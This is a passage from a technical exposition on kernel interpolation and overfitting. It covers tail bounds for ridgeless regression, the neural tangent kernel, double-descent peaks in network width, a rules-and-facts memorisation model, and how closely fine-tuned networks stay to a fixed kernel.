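The curves so far describe average or typical errors. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, asked how often a particular training set gives a much larger one. They studied linear regression with independent input coordinates, averaging over the noise and coefficients but not over the training inputs. For fixed n and d, the probability that the ridgeless error exceeds a large value x falls only like

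x^(−(|d − n| + 1)/2).

The cause is a single eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix that happens to be close to zero. The error from noise contains its reciprocal, which has no upper limit. With a ridge penalty λ, the corresponding term is at most 1/(4λ).

If d and n differ by 2, the exponent is −1.5. The error then has a finite mean but infinite variance, so an average over 50 simulated training sets could be far from the true mean. With n = 990 and d = 1,000, the exponent is −5.5, so in the tail an error ten times larger is about 300,000 times rarer.

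When n and d grow in proportion, the probability that the ridgeless fit's error exceeds its limiting value by any fixed amount is roughly exp(−½·|1 − d/n|·n log n). With a fixed ridge, the corresponding probability is at most exp(−cn²) for some c > 0. Zhu and Lu proved that when d exceeds n, every linear predictor that fits the labels exactly, not only the one with the smallest norm, has a tail at least as heavy as the ridgeless fit's. But the difference between ridge and ridgeless has little practical importance far from the threshold d = n. At n = 100 and d = 200, the leading term for the ridgeless fit is already about 10^(−100).

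These theorems do not cover non-linear kernels. A substantial built-in ridge should give similar protection, because it usually keeps the eigenvalues of K away from zero. The protection is weaker if two inputs nearly coincide or if the kernel puts little weight on high degrees. The label-free variance calculation from the first section uses the actual training inputs, so it can detect an unlucky sample that an average curve would miss.

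## Applying the kernel results to neural networks

Much of the interest in kernel interpolation comes from neural networks, which can also fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. A neural network is a function f(x) with many adjustable weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that most reduces the training error. For a very wide network trained under certain conditions, this process ends at a kernel interpolant, and the earlier theorems apply. Networks used in practice usually meet only some of these conditions.

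### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined a kernel from the network's derivatives with respect to its weights θ_p:

k(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_p).

Two inputs are similar if a small change in the weights affects the outputs at both in the same way. Suppose the training error is ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and the steps are very small. Each weight then moves at the rate −Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ_p, so the output at x changes at the rate

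df(x)/dt = −Σ k(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

If k stays fixed during training, this is gradient descent for kernel regression, which fits the directions with the largest eigenvalues fastest. As t goes to infinity the network becomes

f₀(x) + k(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the network before training. If f₀ is zero, this is the interpolant.

In general k depends on the weights and changes as they move. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change vanishes as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. With one hidden layer of m neurons, the network is

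f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼφ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

where φ is a fixed non-linear function called the activation. Each neuron's effect on the output is of order 1/√m. If all m neurons change by order 1/√m, the output changes by order 1, which is enough to fit the labels. The kernel is an average over the neurons, so it changes by only about 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 1%, ignoring constants.

The theorem assumes independent standard Gaussian starting weights, division by the square root of the width at each layer, and a smooth activation. The training set and training time stay fixed as the width grows. For training to reach an exact fit, K must also be positive definite, which Jacot and colleagues proved for distinct inputs on a sphere and any non-polynomial activation.

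*From Approximation to Emergence* outlines the argument used in proofs for finite widths. While the weights stay near their starting values, K also stays close to its starting value. If K has no eigenvalue near zero, the training error falls quickly, so the weights have little time to move. In a wide enough network, they move so little that K stays close to its starting value and the error keeps falling quickly until training ends.

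A random starting function f₀ is usually not zero. On average, it increases the error by the bias the interpolant would have if the target were f₀. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) describe two ways to remove this extra error without changing the kernel: subtracting f₀ throughout training, or training the scaled difference between two networks that start out identical.

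### A bound for wide networks

Liang and colleagues extended their error bound to kernels that equal ‖x‖‖x′‖ times a power series in the cosine of the angle between x and x′. The series must have no negative coefficients and infinitely many positive ones. For n between about d^ℓ log d and d^(ℓ+1)/log d, the excess error is with high probability at most

C·(d^ℓ/n + n log d/d^(ℓ+1)).

The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network has this form. Liang and colleagues combine the bound with a 2018 theorem by Du and colleagues, which implies that a sufficiently wide, suitably initialised network converges to the interpolant. The earlier assumptions about the inputs and target still apply, including the strong smoothness condition on the target.

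Their worked example is a network with one hidden layer and the activation max(u, 0), known as ReLU. They add a constant coordinate √d to every input. On the sphere, the cosine between two extended inputs is u = (1 + t)/2, where t is the cosine between the original ones, and the kernel is proportional to

2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²).

(The paper has 3 instead of 2 because of a slip in one constant, which does not affect the bound.) Without the added coordinate, this kernel would have no weight on degrees 3, 5, 7 and so on.

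Expanding the formula in powers of t gives relative ridges of 0.39, 0.95 and 3.8 at degrees 1, 2 and 3. By the limiting formula for a threshold, fitted noise adds 0.41σ², 0.18σ² and 0.03σ² to the error when n = N(d,k). For the kernel e^t, the added error rises from 0.24σ² to 0.50σ² over the same degrees. The ReLU kernel's weights fall slowly at high degrees, so the built-in ridge becomes stronger relative to each successive degree. A wide network of this kind should therefore show almost no third peak. The drawback is that it learns more slowly, needing more than four times N(d,3) training points to recover half the amplitude of a cubic component.

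### Peaks in the number of parameters

These peaks occur as the sample grows. Adlam and Pennington instead fixed the sample size and varied the width m of a finite network, using its tangent kernel for kernel regression. Their inputs were standard Gaussian, and another random network generated the labels.

A network with one hidden layer of width m and input dimension d has about md parameters. Its tangent kernel is the sum of a part from the first-layer weights and a part from the output weights. The first part has rank at most md, so it can fit all n labels once the number of parameters reaches n. The second has rank at most m, so it can fit them only when m reaches n, which takes about nd parameters. If d grows in proportion to n, the first transition occurs when the number of parameters is linear in n, and the second when it is quadratic in n. With n = 24,000 and d = 3,000, the transitions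 occur at widths of 8 and 24,000, or about 24,000 and 72 million parameters.

The second peak is surprising because the network can fit every label long before the second transition. The peak comes from the output-weight part of the kernel, which has eigenvalues close to zero near m = n and would produce a tall spike on its own. But in high dimension the first-layer part is approximately a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity, and the identity term acts as a built-in ridge that reduces the spike to a small bump. When Adlam and Pennington lowered the variance of the initial output weights, which weakens this ridge, the bump became a spike.

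Their exact formula covers the quadratic transition but does not prove that one kernel has both peaks. Their simulations showed both peaks for a single kernel and for a ReLU network trained by gradient descent with n = 6,000 and d = 750. The network's error differed noticeably from the kernel's at small widths, where the kernel can change during training, and the difference shrank as the width increased.

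Width affects the two kinds of peak differently. At a fixed width and with noisy labels, Adlam and Pennington found peaks in the error near n = d and n = m as the sample grew. The peak at n = d is the first threshold of the infinite-width kernel, and it remains when the network is widened. The peak at n = m exists only because the width is finite, so it moves to larger samples as the network widens. The best width is sometimes finite. In one very noisy example, the error was lowest between the two transitions.

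### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

One argument for using kernels to explain neural networks is that both can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well on new data. Kernel regression in high dimension also offers a mechanism for this, because the low-degree components of the fitted function fit the signal while the high-degree components fit the noise with narrow spikes.

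Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied a problem in which memorisation is useful. The inputs are Gaussian, and n is proportional to d. A fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follow a rule, the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ for an unknown vector w. The rest are "facts", which are random labels of 1 or −1. The training data does not mark which labels are facts, so the facts look like ordinary label noise. A good predictor must apply the rule to new inputs and also reproduce the facts.

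In this regime only two properties of the kernel matter, the weight μ₁ on degree 1 and the total weight μ_{>1} above it. We can find the best penalty with the previous section's rule. The labels have mean square 1, and their linear part has energy F₁ = (2/π)(1 − ε)². The remaining 1 − F₁ acts as noise, so the best relative ridge is

(1 − F₁)/F₁ = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which agrees with the result that Farné and colleagues derived. If μ_{>1}/μ₁ equals this value, the interpolant recalls every fact and has the lowest rule error that kernel ridge regression can reach in this model. For ε = 0.2 the value is 1.45, and a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of about 0.79√d has this ratio.

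The table compares two standard kernels with this ideal for ε = 0.1 and n ≈ 2.2d, using values calculated from the limiting formulas. The kernels correspond to infinitely wide networks with a fixed random first layer. Erf is a smooth step-shaped activation.

| Kernel | μ_{>1}/μ₁ | Interpolant's rule error | Rule error at best λ | Facts misclassified at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 0.09 | 22.1% | 20.8% | 17% |
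| ReLU | 0.36 | 21.2% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Ideal | 0.94 | 20.8% | 20.8% | 0% |

All three interpolants reproduce every fact, and none has a rule error more than about 1.3 percentage points above the best. The best possible method of any kind has a rule error of 20.1%. Exact fitting therefore raises the rule error only slightly here. A penalty that lowers the rule error can erase many facts if the built-in ridge is too small.

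This is a limited kind of memory, because the model tests recall only at the exact training inputs, whereas a person who knows a fact can usually recognise the question when it is reworded.

Kernels also learn the rule slowly. With squared loss, the rule error falls like (n/d)^(−1/2) for every kernel and penalty, compared with (n/d)^(−1) for the best possible method. For ε = 0.2 and n = 100d, the leading terms give errors of about 3.8% for kernels and 0.9% for the best method. Under squared loss, the non-linear part of the sign function acts as noise that does not shrink as the sample grows. Farné and colleagues conjecture the same slow rate for the hinge loss and leave open whether a network could recall the facts and still achieve the faster rate.

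### What networks gain by changing their features

A fixed kernel on the sphere cannot learn a degree-k component until n is comparable to d^k. A network can avoid this limit by moving its first-layer weights towards the directions the target function depends on, a process called feature learning.

A short calculation proves that the gap can be large. Let the inputs be uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, with noiseless labels from the target

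f\*(x) = 0.71x₁ + 0.29(x₁³ − 3x₁).

The linear and cubic parts each have an energy of about 0.5. Take a network with neurons φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ), and start with every wⱼ = 0, varied biases bⱼ, and output weights that make the total output zero. The first gradient step then moves every wⱼ along the same line, given by the vector

v = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The mean of v points along the first coordinate axis and has length 0.71, so its squared length is about 0.5. The sampling errors in the d coordinates of v have a total squared length of about d/n, which is 0.01 when d = 1,000 and n = 100,000. The squared cosine between v and the correct direction is therefore about 0.98.

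After this step, the network's neurons depend on the input only through ⟨v, x⟩. Refitting the output weights on fresh examples is therefore a regression in one variable, which is easy with enough neurons. The best function of ⟨v, x⟩ fails to capture about 4% of the target's energy. This fraction is generally of order d/n, so a sample size proportional to d is enough for any fixed accuracy.

A rotation-invariant kernel captures on average at most a fraction n/N(d,3) of the cubic energy, by the symmetry argument of Ghorbani and colleagues. This is 0.06% with 100,000 points, and capturing half of the cubic energy on average takes at least 84 million points. The network therefore needs on the order of d samples, and the kernel d³. The network's advantage depends on the target's linear term, because for the purely cubic target x₁³ − 3x₁ the vector v is almost entirely sampling error.

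*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) experimentally compared networks with their own tangent kernels. Some targets depended on only a few directions. Others were sums of products that build on one another, like the earlier example with x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃. Beyond about 1,000 training points, the networks' errors on both kinds of target were orders of magnitude lower than the kernels'. On CIFAR-10 images, the network and its kernel had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 points.

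How much a kernel changes is a poor predictor of how much the network gains. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues found similar kernel changes with true and shuffled labels, although shuffled labels contain nothing to learn. In a fully connected network, multiplying the output by 100 removed the difference in kernel change between true and shuffled labels but barely altered the test error.

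Farné and colleagues also found that learned features help with memorisation. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with 1,228 randomly labelled pictures of cars among the 6,144 training images. They then froze every layer except the last and refitted that layer with a range of ridge penalties. With random features, the fit with the lowest test error failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With features learned by a four-layer network, the fit with the lowest test error reproduced all of them. The kernel theory includes this trade-off between test error and memorisation, but it does not explain how training produced features that avoid it.

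### How close practical networks stay to a fixed kernel

According to *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026), whether a network behaves like a kernel depends on factors including the size of the starting weights, the scale of the output and the learning rate. Training from scratch often changes the kernel at first. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), the kernel of an image model changed sharply during the first 50 of 800 passes through the data and then settled. That measurement used only ten training images.

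Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an already trained model, can stay much closer to a fixed kernel. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned language models with linear approximations around their starting weights, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained to imitate example answers. The linear approximation also started to become inaccurate when reinforcement learning on hard problems continued for longer.

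Other work on fine-tuning supports a weaker form of stability. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's tangent kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same directions. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel remains stable for sufficiently wide pretrained networks containing transformer decoders, the components of most language models.

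Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, enforced kernel behaviour by penalizing the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. They proved a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, and noted that linear behaviour does not always appear without such a penalty. For the linear approximation, however, this penalty is exactly a ridge, so a model fine-tuned this way is doing kernel ridge regression and no longer interpolates.

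### Which results carry over

The theorems about squared error apply to a very wide network if it starts as the zero function, uses the scaling described above and trains in small steps until it fits every label. The inputs and target must also satisfy each theorem's conditions, and the relevant spectrum is the tangent kernel's.

The variance formula assumes that the kernel does not depend on the label noise. In fine-tuning, the pretrained kernel satisfies this assumption because it exists before the new labels arrive. If a fine-tuned model stays close to its linear approximation and fits its labels by squared error, one could estimate the spectrum of the pretrained kernel and use the effective-ridge formulas. The thresholds at d, d² and d³ would not apply, since pretrained features are not polynomials of evenly spread inputs. The reinforcement-learning results support the linear approximation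 but do not test benign overfitting, because reinforcement learning has no fixed set of noisy labels to fit.

If the kernel changes in response to the training labels, the final kernel depends on the noise in those labels. Even if the trained network is an interpolant for that kernel, its predictions are no longer linear in the labels, and the formulas for bias and variance no longer hold. The minimum sample sizes for learning polynomial components of each degree don't apply either, as the cubic example shows.

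It is harder to say whether the kernel mechanism explains why fitting noise does so little harm in ordinary networks. The image classifiers of Mallinar and colleagues overfitted in a tempered way, as many kernels do in fixed dimension, but nearest-neighbour methods do too, so tempered overfitting alone doesn't show that the kernel mechanism is responsible. Networks can also overfit benignly in more than one way. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) obtains benign overfitting within the kernel regime with specially chosen initial weights. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) analyses it in networks whose features change during training, and cites earlier work that found a sharp transition between benign and harmful overfitting in such networks.

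Similar error curves are therefore not enough to identify the mechanism. A more direct test would be to train the same network twice from the same starting weights, changing one training label between runs, and measure how far from that label's input the predictions differ. If they differ only near that input, that would support the kernel explanation.
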